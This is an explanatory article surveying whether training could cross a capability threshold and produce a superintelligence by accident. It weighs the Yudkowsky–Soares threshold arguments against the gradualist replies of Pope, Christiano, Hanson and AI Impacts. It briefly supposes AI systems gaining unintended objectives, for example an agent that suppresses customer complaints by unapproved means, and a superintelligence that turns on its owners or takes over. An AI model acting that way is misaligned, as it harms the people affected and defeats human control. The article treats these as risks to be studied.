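# Sudden capability thresholds in AI training and whether a superintelligence might emerge by accident

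## What it would mean for a superintelligence to emerge by accident

A superintelligence is a hypothetical AI system that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly all cognitive work, including physics, law, programming, military planning and persuasion. A chess program that beats the world champion does not qualify, because it can do nothing else. People who study the risks of AI ask whether a superintelligence could appear by accident, when a developer trains a new model expecting a moderate improvement on the last one and gets something far more capable. They worry about this because developers train AI systems instead of designing them part by part, and so learn much of what a system can do only after it exists.

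"Superintelligence" now also has a looser official use in the United States. President Trump has instructed federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). This usage includes ordinary chatbots, so it doesn't help explain the older meaning.

A system could be dangerous while falling well short of the older meaning of superintelligence. Pachocki (2026), the chief scientist of OpenAI, writes in *An Alien Mind* that an AI needs to surpass enough human abilities, but not all of them, to become very useful or very dangerous.

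### How developers make a model

Present-day AI systems are built around large language models. These are neural networks, which are mathematical functions with billions or trillions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Before training, the parameters are random and the output is gibberish.

*Compression and Intelligence* (Greene, 2026) describes pretraining, the first stage of training. A program takes a stretch of text from a very large corpus, and the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The program compares those probabilities with the token that actually follows and computes, for each parameter, which way a slight change would have made that token more likely. It adjusts all the parameters slightly in those directions and moves on to the next stretch. Elmore, in *AI is found, not designed*, describes this as a search across a landscape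 where each point is a combination of parameter values and the height is the model's error. The program cannot survey the whole landscape, so it keeps stepping down the local slope.

The error has an exact definition. If the model gave the true next token a probability p, the surprisal of that token is −log₂ p bits: 1 bit for a probability of 1/2, 3 bits for a probability of 1/8. The loss is the average surprisal over all T tokens of a text:

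loss = (1/T) · Σ −log₂ p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

A model that gave those two probabilities to the tokens of a two-token text would have a loss of 2 bits. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, here 2² = 4, so the model was on average as uncertain as if it were picking among four equally likely tokens. Lower is better for both. Greene explains that the loss is also the smallest number of bits per token needed to store the text using the model. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) describes pretraining as training a compressor in this sense.

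Predicting text well takes a broad range of skills. The training corpus contains worked sums, computer programs, legal arguments and chess games, and a model cannot predict the next line of a proof well without learning something about how proofs work. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) compared many language models on how few bits per character they needed to encode a body of text and on how they scored on benchmarks. Average scores rose almost linearly with prediction quality. However, *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* gives a mathematical argument that perplexity, a related measure of prediction quality, can be a poor basis for choosing between models.

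After pretraining comes reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. The model attempts a task, such as a programming problem. An automatic check or another AI model scores the attempt, and the training program adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Kaplan (2026), chief science officer of Claude's developer, Anthropic, says in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that this stage teaches models to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful and honest assistants. Much of the reward depends on results. Pachocki says OpenAI tries not to supervise the written reasoning its models produce on the way to an answer, so even the methods a model uses to solve hard problems are largely found through training.

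Programmers specify how a network learns, as CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, puts it, but they don't write in its abilities. Nobody types in that apples grow on trees or that the verb "bring" needs an object, yet trained models end up with both. Someone can explain what each part of a car does for the whole, but a trained model is a mass of random-looking numbers, and its makers find out what it can do by trying it. Pachocki calls AI "grown more than designed" and describes OpenAI's large training runs as experiments whose results sometimes surprise the company.

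Developers can still steer a model toward particular abilities through their choice of training data, rewards and model size. Pachocki believes that OpenAI could make its models better at mathematics research in particular, but says the company has put other work first. Developers don't know exactly how much of an ability a model will gain, or what else will come with it.

### What developers can foresee

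The loss is fairly predictable. A scaling law is a fitted formula that gives the loss as a smooth function of model size, data or computing power. Suppose that in a series of small training runs, each tenfold increase in computing power cuts the loss by a tenth, from 3.0 bits to 2.7 and then to 2.43. Before paying for a run with ten times more computing power than the last, the developer can extend the curve and expect a loss of about 2.19 bits.

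A model's loss does not show which abilities it has. When OpenAI published its loss figures in November 2026, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about superintelligence for decades, remarked that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss (quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). In this literature, a capability is something a system can do when properly prompted and equipped, whether or not anyone has tested for it. A model can therefore have a capability before anyone knows how to bring it out. CSET gives the example of a technique found after training, when researchers discovered that models become much better at mathematical tasks if the user simply asks them to think step by step.

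A capability jump is a gain much larger than the earlier trend predicted. One example is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. Anthropic tracks its models on a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, and its best models had been gaining about 16 points a year. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, reading the scores off a chart, puts Mythos Preview some 8 points above a model Anthropic had released two months before. At the old rate, that gain would have taken about six months. A jump by one model does not necessarily put later models above the trend. A comment on *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes Anthropic's own figures, which place the later Claude Opus 4.7 only about a point above the old trend line, within the margin of error.

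### Three senses of "by accident"

An unplanned superintelligence could be unplanned in several respects, and evidence about one of them often does not carry over to the others.

A superintelligence might emerge by accident if developers wanted a more capable model but got more capability than they intended. For example, they might set out to train a somewhat better programming assistant and reach the loss they predicted from the scaling law, but find that the model can do original science at a level nobody had planned for.

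Developers might also get a kind of system that no one intended. Training on one task could produce an agent, a system that makes plans and acts on them, with an objective of its own. An objective is whatever a system's behaviour steadily works towards, and it can differ from what the training rewarded. For example, a company might reward a model for reducing the number of open customer complaints and end up with a system that works to stop customers from complaining at all, by means the company would never have approved. The company could have forecast the system's level of ability perfectly and still been wrong about its objective. Pachocki expects a milder version of this in systems well short of superintelligence. In his view, people are used to thinking of AI as a tool, but some agents will pursue their own objectives.

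Finally, a model might pass a dangerous level of capability without its developers noticing. They would carry on as before because they never ran the test that would have revealed it, or ran it badly. As CSET points out, a test can generally show that a model has a capability, but it cannot show that the model lacks one. Tests also take time. After OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, researchers needed almost a year to design and run trials of whether it helped people plan biological attacks (it did not seem to). This kind of accident can happen even if the developers wanted the capability all along.

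### Why some people reject the word

AI companies openly aim to build superintelligence, and if one succeeded, that would not be an accident in the ordinary sense. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) gave as one reason for building the technology that it would lead to a much better world. In November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed that companies agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed people. Such limits make sense only if companies are already heading towards superintelligence. Altman and Brockman also wrote that they would rather never build it than surrender human control, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic in September 2026, as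 saying of OpenAI and Anthropic, "They are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence".

Calling a disaster an accident doesn't have to excuse anyone, though some also object to the word because it seems to imply that nobody could have seen the disaster coming. People are often blamed for accidents. The US presidential commission that investigated the 1979 partial meltdown of a nuclear reactor at Three Mile Island used "accident" in its title and assigned plenty of blame.

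Both complaints are much weaker if "accidental" describes a particular feature of the event, such as its timing. A company may intend to build a superintelligence eventually without intending to build this one, this year, with this objective. If anything, openly pursuing superintelligence makes such accidents more likely, because it keeps companies training larger models near whatever thresholds exist.

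### Four things that can be sudden

The word "sudden" causes as much confusion as "accident" because it can describe two kinds of change. The first is change over training steps, when a model goes from failing at a task to mastering it within a short stretch of a single run. This happens in grokking, where a model switches late and abruptly from memorising examples to solving new ones. The second is change over model size, when small models fail at a task and a much larger one succeeds. Researchers call this an emergent ability. Since the comparison is between separate models, no single model need have changed abruptly.

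The public sees AI progress over calendar time, which reflects how much companies spend, what methods they invent and when they release models. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, roughly when companies adopted reasoning models and put more effort into reinforcement learning. Models became much more capable in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, even though OpenAI's pretraining loss hardly moved, as Mowshowitz notes. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) estimate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that this loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did in 2022–2025.

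A sudden gain in ability doesn't always have a sudden effect on the world. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) says that computers passed the popular version of the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a human in conversation, "all of a sudden", and that not much about the world changed. Ability can also grow slowly for years and then have a large effect within months, because a system that can almost do a job is little more useful than one that cannot do it at all.

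Three-digit addition shows how the same improvement can be smooth on one measure and abrupt on another. As language models grew, the share of sums that they got entirely right stayed low and then shot up, while their accuracy on the individual digits, CSET reports, rose smoothly. The two findings fit together, since a sum is right only if every digit is. More generally, if a task has n steps and a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, it completes the whole task with probability pⁿ. For a task of twenty steps:

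| Chance of getting each step right | Chance of completing the task |
| --- | --- |
| 80% | 1% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

From the top row to the bottom, reliability per step improves by about a quarter, and the chance of finishing the job rises about seventyfold. If the job is breaking into a computer network, the network's owners will care about the chance of finishing, shown in the right-hand column.

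The present dispute is about companies that work hard to make their models more capable, and about how far the results could exceed what they expected. The two main questions are whether training could cross some threshold and produce a superintelligence that its makers did not foresee, and, if it did, whether the system would have objectives that people could safely live with. In older fiction, by contrast, a telephone system or a defence network suddenly becomes intelligent once it grows large enough, though nobody had tried to make it so. Some press coverage still resembles this. The television programme *60 Minutes*, for example, described AI systems as "teaching themselves" skills, but CSET notes that this was never part of any scientific definition of emergence.

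## The case that a threshold could be crossed without warning

People who expect a threshold argue that steady increases in ordinary ingredients, such as model size or training quality, can carry a system past a point where its abilities start to grow much faster, and that nobody knows where such points are. The best-known defenders of this view are Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence. Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of AI that would work like a brain, reaches a similar conclusion from a different argument.

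### Chain reactions

Turing (1950) compared minds to atomic piles, the first nuclear reactors. A neutron entering a small pile causes a disturbance that soon dies away, but in a large enough pile the disturbance grows until it destroys the pile. Turing thought most human minds were "subcritical", like the small pile, because an idea put to them produces on average less than one idea in reply. A few are "supercritical" and turn one idea into a whole theory. Animal minds seemed to him clearly subcritical. He asked whether anyone could make a supercritical machine, but he admitted that he had no very convincing argument and called the comparison a recitation "tending to produce belief".

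If each neutron gives rise to an average of k neutrons in the next generation, one neutron leads to kⁿ neutrons after n generations. After 1,000 generations, the neutron population shrinks to about 0.00004 of its original size if k is 0.99, but grows about 21,000-fold if k is 1.01. The two piles may differ only by a little uranium, and the same physics governs both.

In 1942 Enrico Fermi deliberately started a self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction. His team stacked uranium and graphite in layers under the stands of a sports ground at the University of Chicago, and he calculated that k, the average number of further fissions each fission causes, would reach 1 between the 56th and 57th layers. According to *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Fermi raised k to 1.0006 and let the reaction run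 for 28 minutes. Radioactivity doubled every two minutes, increasing about 16,000-fold over 14 doublings. If he had raised k by another 0.65%, the reaction would have run out of control. Yudkowsky and Soares think he avoided disaster because he understood the rules governing the reaction beforehand, and that AI developers understand their own systems far less well.

Yudkowsky had made the comparison before, in his chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). He retells the story of Fermi's pile and concludes that an AI's abilities could leap upward once it passes a critical point. He also warns of researchers who build an AI by combining algorithms that happen to work, without deeply understanding the whole system.

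However, a pile below the threshold already behaves in a way that would alert a careful observer. The total number of neutrons that descend from one neutron, counting the first, is 1 + k + k² + …, which equals 1/(1−k) when k is below 1. This total rises steeply as k approaches 1:

| k | Average number of neutrons after 1,000 generations | Total over all generations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | practically none | 10 |
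| 0.99 | 0.00004 | 100 |
| 0.999 | 0.37 | 1,000 |
| 1.001 | 2.7 | no limit |
| 1.01 | 21,000 | no limit |

A physicist can measure the response as the pile grows, plot its inverse, 1−k, and estimate where the line will reach zero. If AI had a threshold of this kind, developers might likewise see a steep rise in how much their systems did with each new idea.

How much warning the developers got would depend on how much each new model raised k. Suppose each one raised it by 0.06, from 0.83 to 0.89 to 0.95 to 1.01. The total response would go from about 6 to 9 to 20, and then grow without limit. The developers would have seen two encouraging improvements, with no obvious reason to expect the next to be different in kind. They would also have to know what to measure, and nobody has identified a quantity in AI that works like k.

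The comparison is informative about AI only if some process in AI development is driven by its own results. The most literal candidate is AI that helps build better AI. Yudkowsky and Soares cite human evolution as evidence that intelligence itself can have a threshold.

### Humans and chimpanzees

In *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, another part of the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares answer the question in the title with "Probably". Their main evidence is a comparison between humans and chimpanzees, and Soares has made much the same argument elsewhere. It goes roughly as follows:

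1. Human and chimpanzee brains have nearly the same parts. Humans have no extra module for engineering, and the main visible difference is that their brains are three or four times larger.
2. This difference built up gradually. Our ancestors' brains kept getting slightly bigger and slightly better.
3. The gap in what the two species can do is nevertheless enormous, and it opened quickly by the standards of evolution.
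4. Natural selection never rewarded rocket engineering. Humans acquired some general ability to work things out, and it later turned out to cover rockets.
5. So gradual changes to the same kind of brain can produce an abrupt change in ability.
6. Developers also enlarge and improve neural networks gradually, so the same could happen with AI.

A factor of three or four is small by the standards of AI. GPT-2 had about 1.5 billion parameters. GPT-4, released four years later, had about 1.8 trillion by an unofficial estimate, roughly a thousand times more. Yudkowsky and Soares say they don't know whether another such increase would be enough, or whether AI needs a wholly different design and a decade of further science.

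Soares, in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), calls the transition he expects a "sharp left turn". At some point, he thinks, a team will train an AI that copes well with situations far outside its training and masters fields such as physics, bioengineering and psychology, without specific training for its most impressive feats. He expects this because many different tasks depend on the same general skills for forming accurate beliefs and making useful plans, so training on almost any of them pushes a system towards those skills. He adds that nothing comparable pushes a system's objectives towards the ones its makers want. His argument doesn't require AI that rewrites itself, he argues, because humans outstripped the other animals without being able to redesign their own brains.

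This view predicts little that anyone could check beforehand. Soares concedes that people who are sceptical now are likely to remain so until it is too late, because they have already seen most of the evidence he expects before the turn.

A crossing could look abrupt to people even without an abrupt change inside the system. Yudkowsky argues in the 2008 chapter that people misjudge the scale of intelligence because they compare humans with one another. On a scale that starts with an amoeba, the distance from the village idiot to Einstein is a small dot, so a machine that improves at a steady rate could pass through the human range before anyone had adjusted to its arrival. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) gives the example of the board game Go. Within a year, Go programs went from never having beaten even the weakest human professionals in a match to never losing one to the best. A later program,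 AlphaGo Zero, went from no knowledge of the game to superhuman play in three days. But Go has exact rules and a clear winner, so a program can learn from enormous numbers of games against itself. A system learning diplomacy or how to run a company doesn't get perfect feedback in such quantities.

### Pope's reply

In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, the AI researcher Quintin Pope (2023) accepts that humans shot ahead, but gives a different cause. He explains that in most species, what an animal learns dies with it, and only its genes, which change very slowly, pass to the next generation. Humans got around this by passing on some of their knowledge through culture.

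By Pope's rough estimate, a brain that makes two learning updates a second makes about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while evolution makes one. Even if people pass on only a ten-thousandth of what they learn, culture advances about 100,000 times faster than biological evolution. On this account, individual brains improved smoothly, and the sudden change came when a vast amount of learning that used to be lost with each generation began to accumulate.

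Pope argues that AI training has no such hidden reserve. Developers put most of their computing power into one large model and keep what it learns, rather than training billions of models, deleting them all and keeping only a slight change to the design. Pope doubts that OpenAI used as much computing power to tune GPT-4's design and training process as it did for the final training run. He also cites a method that nested one learning process inside another and used 10 to 40 times more computation on the inner one. Later researchers removed almost all of that inner computation and got about the same performance. He concludes that nobody should use human evolution as evidence about the speed of AI progress, even as an illustration.

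Pope's account is a serious problem for step 5 of the argument above. If culture caused the break, we can learn little from the difference between humans and chimpanzees about what happens when a developer makes a network three times larger. But nobody has established that his history is right. Many animals pass on behaviour through imitation and parental teaching, so critics find it odd that such a large advantage would have gone unused for so long. Some of them suspect that culture was itself a threshold, which humans crossed when ideas began to spread from brain to brain faster than they died out. In that case, a small change in brains would have set off a chain reaction among people rather than inside one head.

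In *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, Byrnes objects that Pope's story leaves out most of what makes culture powerful. He says that progress requires people to generate and share ideas, select the good ones, and keep building on them. Pope expects no future leap from sharing alone because language models took in human ideas on a huge scale from the start. Byrnes illustrates the whole process with a group of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper, who come out knowing more mathematics although they received no new data. When he wrote, he thought that publicly available models could not do this to any significant degree, because whatever a model worked out in one conversation did not become a permanent part of its knowledge.

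*Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* objects that explaining one development in human history is a poor reason to stop citing evolution altogether. By that standard, people would have to discard most arguments from historical comparison. Pope's stronger claim seems excessive, but the objection doesn't refute his narrower one, because a comparison loses much of its force when the cause of the original development is absent from the new case.

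Pope still thinks AI could advance very quickly. AI systems might speed up AI research or gather their own training data, for example by running and analysing biological experiments much faster than human scientists can. He expects either process to be less abrupt than the rise of humans and to allow time for experiments along the way.

### A missing piece

Pope's reply works well against the claim that a bigger network will leap ahead because bigger brains did, but less well against the idea that a single weakness is holding AI back. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest in *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?* that this weakness could be poor long-term memory or a failure to keep learning after training. It could also be the architecture, or basic design, of the network. Modern chatbots came from an architecture invented in 2017 that matured around 2022, and another change of that size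 could follow.

An employee with expert knowledge of law, accounting and programming who forgot each day's work overnight could answer hard questions but couldn't run a two-year project. If a doctor cured the forgetting, the employee could suddenly do far more without having learned any more law or accounting. An AI system that has most of the abilities it needs could make a similar jump when it gains the missing one. The longer that ability stayed missing, the more the others would improve, and the larger the jump would be when it arrived.

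A developer could cross a threshold by accident, by getting more capability than it intended. A company might improve its model's memory because customers were tired of repeating themselves, then find that the model could now carry out long research projects. The company's scaling laws would be poor predictors of this gain, because they describe how performance changes when a developer enlarges the same kind of system.

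The argument works only if the missing piece is of little use until it is nearly complete. But a developer can give a model a crude memory, such as a searchable file of notes, long before anyone invents a good one, and each version brings part of the benefit. Customers and safety researchers would then see the gains arrive gradually. Yudkowsky and Soares have no evidence that memory, or any other particular ability, will arrive all at once. They say that, for all anyone knows, any of a dozen factors could be the missing piece. That makes the idea hard to rule out, but also hard to assign a probability to.

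### A small team with a new method

In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Byrnes argues that there is a fairly simple "core of intelligence" that language models lack and that someone will eventually discover. His evidence is the human brain. The instructions for building one fit in the genome, which is rather small, and the cortex, its outer layer, appears to be a largely uniform learning system. Yet with this one design, humans learned to farm, do science and build rockets, none of which our ancestors needed on the savannah.

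Byrnes's estimates differ greatly from those of most people in the field. He guesses that the new method could train a system from scratch to human level on something like one consumer gaming graphics card. He thinks that once the method showed any clear sign of leading to human-level AI, researchers would need only about 0 to 30 person-years of more work to reach superintelligence. *AI 2027*, a well-known forecast based on language models, puts the same gap at millions of person-years. Byrnes expects the gap to last at most two years, and he does not rule out a single training run passing both points in the same week. The system would not need to improve itself for this to happen, although it might.

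He expects the gap to be small because the new method would not start by imitating people. Language models became useful early because they learned from human text. A system that had to work everything out itself would look unimpressive for a long time, like AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess and Go from scratch. It took a lot of work to get such a program to the level of a good human player, but very little more to get it far beyond that. Researchers might therefore ignore the new method until it was almost too late. If it needed so little computing power, tens of thousands of groups could use it, so governments would gain little from watching the largest data centres.

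The obvious objection is that somebody would already have found such a method if it existed. Byrnes concedes that technologies with huge profit potential rarely make sudden breakthroughs that could have happened many years earlier, but he offers a few exceptions, such as wheels on suitcases and Bitcoin. He adds that many mathematical proofs look elegant in hindsight but took a lot of work to discover. Causal inference, the study of how to tell causes from mere correlations, also confused researchers for decades until Judea Pearl and others found a simple framework for it. Other critics expect language models to discover the new method themselves, as one more step in a gradual process. Byrnes doubts this because he thinks language models will remain research tools, like search engines. He also says that his worries are about what happens after the method is discovered, whoever or whatever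 discovers it.

A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* doubts that a method with a simple core would be developed quickly. The commenter says that much of what makes modern language models work would fit in a 30-page guide, but researchers still needed many years to get there. Developers might also combine the new method with existing language models, which would make it useful earlier and spread out the gains. Byrnes, the essay's author, replies that slow progress requires a bottleneck that is slow to remove, and he can't think of one. This is a weak point in his case, since people often fail to foresee what will slow a project down. His conclusion also depends on his belief that language models will never reach superintelligence, which he states but does not defend in the essay. He estimates that more than 95% of the people working on AI safety and governance expect a smooth path from language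 models to superintelligence.

### Predicting text is harder than writing it

Yudkowsky's 2023 essay *GPTs are predictors, not imitators* argues that a model trained on human text can become much more capable than the humans who wrote it, contrary to a common assumption. (GPT is the type of language model behind ChatGPT.) A person writing a text can put down whatever comes to mind, but the model has to predict what that person will write next, which can be much harder.

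Suppose a web page lists large numbers, each followed by the two primes that someone multiplied to get it. The author only had to multiply, but to predict the primes, a model would have to factor the large number, which is so difficult that some encryption depends on it. If the model can only guess, each digit of the first prime adds log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, to its total surprisal, so a 100-digit prime adds about 330 bits. A model that could factor the number would avoid nearly all of that. Less artificial text can also be harder to predict than to write. People may spend an hour on a verse that the model has to predict in one pass, and they make mistakes that an ideal predictor would anticipate.

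The training task has no ceiling at human level, so training a model only to predict text better does not guarantee that its abilities will stay below ours. Critics mostly accept this but deny that it helps much in predicting what training will produce. For example, in a version of rock-paper-scissors where each player sees the opponent's move in advance but in encrypted form, perfect play would require breaking the encryption. A program trained on this game would almost certainly not learn to do that and would keep winning a third of the time. Likewise, a model with limited computing power will mainly learn patterns that are common and take little computation to learn.

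Byrnes is closer to the critics on this point. He thinks language models get nearly all their power from imitating people and are naturally limited to existing human knowledge. So people who expect a sudden jump disagree about whether models like today's could make it. This disagreement matters less for current systems than it used to, because reinforcement learning can also reward solutions that no human has written down.

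### How much depends on thresholds

Yudkowsky and Soares think it fairly likely that an AI will learn to improve itself and become superintelligent at unprecedented speed, but they say their case for catastrophe doesn't depend on a sudden jump. It only requires AI to keep getting better at predicting and steering the world until it surpasses people. They expect such a system to have the wrong objectives, so they expect the result to be fatal whether it happens quickly or slowly.

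Thresholds matter to Yudkowsky and Soares mainly because of timing. If there may be a threshold that nobody can locate, governments that wait until AI is slightly better than people at everything before deciding what to do could have very little time to act. They could wait that long if progress were sure to be smooth. Yudkowsky and Soares compare waiting to watching early hominids make fire and deciding to pay attention once they are halfway to the Moon, a point that took millions of years to reach and left only two days of travel.

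## The case that superintelligence would not arrive by surprise

People who doubt that a superintelligence could take its makers by surprise do so for two different reasons. Gradualists expect very powerful AI, perhaps soon, but think slightly weaker systems will come first and change the world enough for everyone to notice. Others think superintelligence depends on inventions nobody has made yet, so no company could create it by accident while training larger versions of today's models.

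### A slightly worse version first

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, set out the best-known gradualist argument in his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*, which Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) later debated at length. A "takeoff" is the period in which AI goes from having little influence on the world to having an overwhelming one. Christiano reasons as follows:

1. For almost any technology, a slightly worse version is easier to build than the real thing.
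2. Many people want powerful AI and would profit from a slightly worse version, so somebody will build that one first.
3. A slightly worse version of an incredibly powerful AI would have almost as large an effect on the economy and on military power.
4. The incredibly powerful AI will therefore arrive in a world that AI has already transformed, probably years after the merely very powerful one.

He also puts the argument in terms of money. If a company can raise enough to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier it was almost certainly worthwhile for someone to spend half as much on a less capable AI that could still transform the world, because they would have made enormous profits in those six months.

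Christiano's test for a slow takeoff is whether world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Even doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, while the world economy now grows by roughly 3% and takes over twenty years to double. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, applied a general form of the test to history. It checked whether output had always doubled over a period four times as long before doubling over the shorter one. It found exceptions only between 4000 and 3000 BC and, most likely, between 10,000 and 4000 BC, though estimates of output that far back are largely guesswork.

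The obvious counterexample to smooth progress is the gap between humans and chimpanzees. Christiano replies that chimpanzees are nearly useless at science because natural selection never favored that kind of usefulness. Traits under selection can improve smoothly while others change abruptly as a side effect. AI developers do try to make each model useful, so he expects usefulness to rise fairly smoothly. He is less sure of this than his role in the debate suggests, and gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

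### Thousands of small insights

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, had made a gradualist case ten years earlier. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the blog posts in which the two argued over whether a single AI could improve itself so fast that the rest of the world could not keep up.

Hanson's favourite example is Douglas Engelbart. In 1962 Engelbart saw that people could use computers to build better computer tools, then use those to build better ones still. By 1968 his team had a working mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Hanson argues that if a small group could ever take over the world with tools that improve one another, this group was unusually well placed to do it. Instead it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson thinks this happened because a few key insights are rarely enough. Most tools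 also need thousands of small ones, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

Robin Hanson thinks minds are like cities, which work well mostly by getting a lot of details right. That is why nobody expects a genius to discover a theory of cities and use it to build one worth trillions more than New York. In a later interview, AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he applies the same idea to insects, whose intelligence he thinks lies largely in doing many small things reliably in complicated surroundings.

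The argument depends on a distinction between a system's architecture, meaning its most important and least modular features, and its content, the many small parts that developers can add or swap. If AI improves mainly by gaining content, and developers share standards and copy one another, then the whole industry might grow very quickly without any one project getting far ahead. If a handful of architectural discoveries matter most, one project could get far ahead. Hanson also thought past trends pointed to a transition, starting sometime in the next century and lasting several years, to economic growth a hundred or a thousand times faster.

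Some of this now looks wrong. Hanson called it "pure fantasy" to expect human-level intelligence from feeding raw data into the right mathematical architecture, and he defended Cyc, a project whose staff entered common-sense knowledge by hand. Language models are much closer to the approach he dismissed than to Cyc. But he also wrote that an AI would have to inherit big chunks of what humanity already knows, which models do through pretraining on human text. Several companies now sell models of similar ability built on much the same architecture, which looks more like the industry Hanson expected than like a single project getting far ahead of the others.

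In *What are reasonable AI fears* (2023), Hanson puts the chance that one AI suddenly outgrows everyone and turns on its owners at much less than one percent. He says that very lumpy advances, technologies that improve abilities across the board, and powerful technologies that stay secret within one project are each rare, so all three together must be rarer still. That would follow easily if the three were independent, but a new way of learning that worked all at once would probably also work across many fields, so a single discovery could be both lumpy and broad.

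### Jumps in the history of technology

Both gradualists rely on the claim that technology seldom jumps, which AI Impacts spent several years checking. Its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* describes how the researchers gathered about ninety suggestions of possible jumps by asking on Facebook and Quora, offering a bounty and searching Google Images for abrupt graphs. They then looked for historical data and ended up with 38 trends. The sample is heavily skewed towards jumps because the researchers were trying to find them.

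They measured each jump in years of earlier progress. For every new record, they worked out the previous rate of improvement and calculated:

size of jump = (improvement since the last record ÷ previous yearly rate) − years since the last record

Suppose a record stood at 600 and had been rising by 2 a year, and five years later someone reached 800. The improvement of 200 is worth 100 years at the old rate and took five, so the jump is 95 years. AI Impacts called a jump of over 100 years "large", and "robust" if a researcher judged that it clearly broke an established trend. (For an exponential trend, the researchers extended the curve instead of a straight line.)

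Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, counts ten events that caused large, robust jumps. They include these:

| Event | What jumped | Years of earlier progress |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy per weight of explosive | about 7,000 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | about 500 |
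| Steamship *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of ship | about 400 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | 351 |
| Superconductor YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Highest temperature at which a material superconducts | 140 |

Twelve of the 38 trends had at least one such jump, according to the project's main page (AI Impacts, 2015). These jumps accounted for about 14% of the progress in an average trend. These figures depend on how the researchers modeled the earlier trend. For example, the ship *Great Eastern* was 400 years ahead of an exponential curve, but only 11 to 13 years ahead of a steeper curve that fits the data on ship sizes better.

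Several of the jumps came from steady progress that didn't show up in the records until the technology could do the whole task. In 1903 the Wright brothers' plane flew at about 30 miles an hour, roughly as fast as the best ocean liners of 1909, but it could not cross an ocean. Planes then gained both speed and range. When one could fly the 1,600 miles or so across the Atlantic, it was about four times as fast as the ships' record. An AI that can do every part of a job except one might follow a similar path.

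Other findings favour Christiano, who would expect jumps to be rarer in whatever people are mainly trying to improve. AI Impacts counted 32 large jumps, including doubtful ones, across 16 trends in features of products, such as the size of ships. It found none in the six trends that tracked how well a product did its main job.

Nuclear weapons are the hardest case for gradualists, and Christiano himself calls them the biggest exception. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from half to twice the power of TNT by weight. The first nuclear weapons had about 4,500 times its power. Grace suggests four reasons for the jump: nuclear weapons used a new source of energy, the Manhattan Project spent about $23 billion in 2018 money, physicists understood the possibility only when it was already worth a huge effort, and a chain reaction needs a critical mass. AI also attracts massive investment,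 but people have expected powerful AI for decades, and whether it has anything like a critical mass is the point in dispute. The bomb was not clearly a cheaper way to cause an explosion, so it was not a jump on every measure. One commenter on *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* argues that people attribute too much of the suddenness to the chain reaction and forget the work of producing enough uranium and plutonium, but another rejects this.

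The study makes it hard to rule out a jump in AI on the grounds that technologies never have them. It puts a loose upper limit of about a third on the share of similar trends that have had a large jump at some point. But it can't establish the odds for AI over the next few years. Trends averaged one large, robust jump per thousand years, which would imply about a 1% chance in a decade. If AI makes a century's worth of ordinary progress in that decade, the 14% figure is a better guide and the risk is much higher.

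Ten years is also a very large jump to require in a field that moves this fast. AI Impacts found no jump that large in chess programs between 1984 and 2018, or when the neural network AlexNet won an image-recognition contest in 2012, though it had only two years of earlier data for AlexNet. Claude Mythos Preview, which made about six months of progress in two, would count as a four-month jump. The study would not have counted even a nine-year jump, though an AI that far ahead of its trend might change the world.

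Some jumps are predictable. Rocket speeds were rising faster than plane speeds, and a ballistic missile must fly very fast to cross an ocean. Grace points out that anyone following both trends in the early 1950s could have foreseen the 1957 jump.

Fifteen of the 38 trends had a sharp change in their rate of progress, and in fourteen of these at least one such change came with a jump. This pattern counts against gradualism if it holds for AI, because a sudden gain would then be a reason to expect more fast progress. However, Grace describes it as a quick observation that needs checking.

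### Inventions nobody has made

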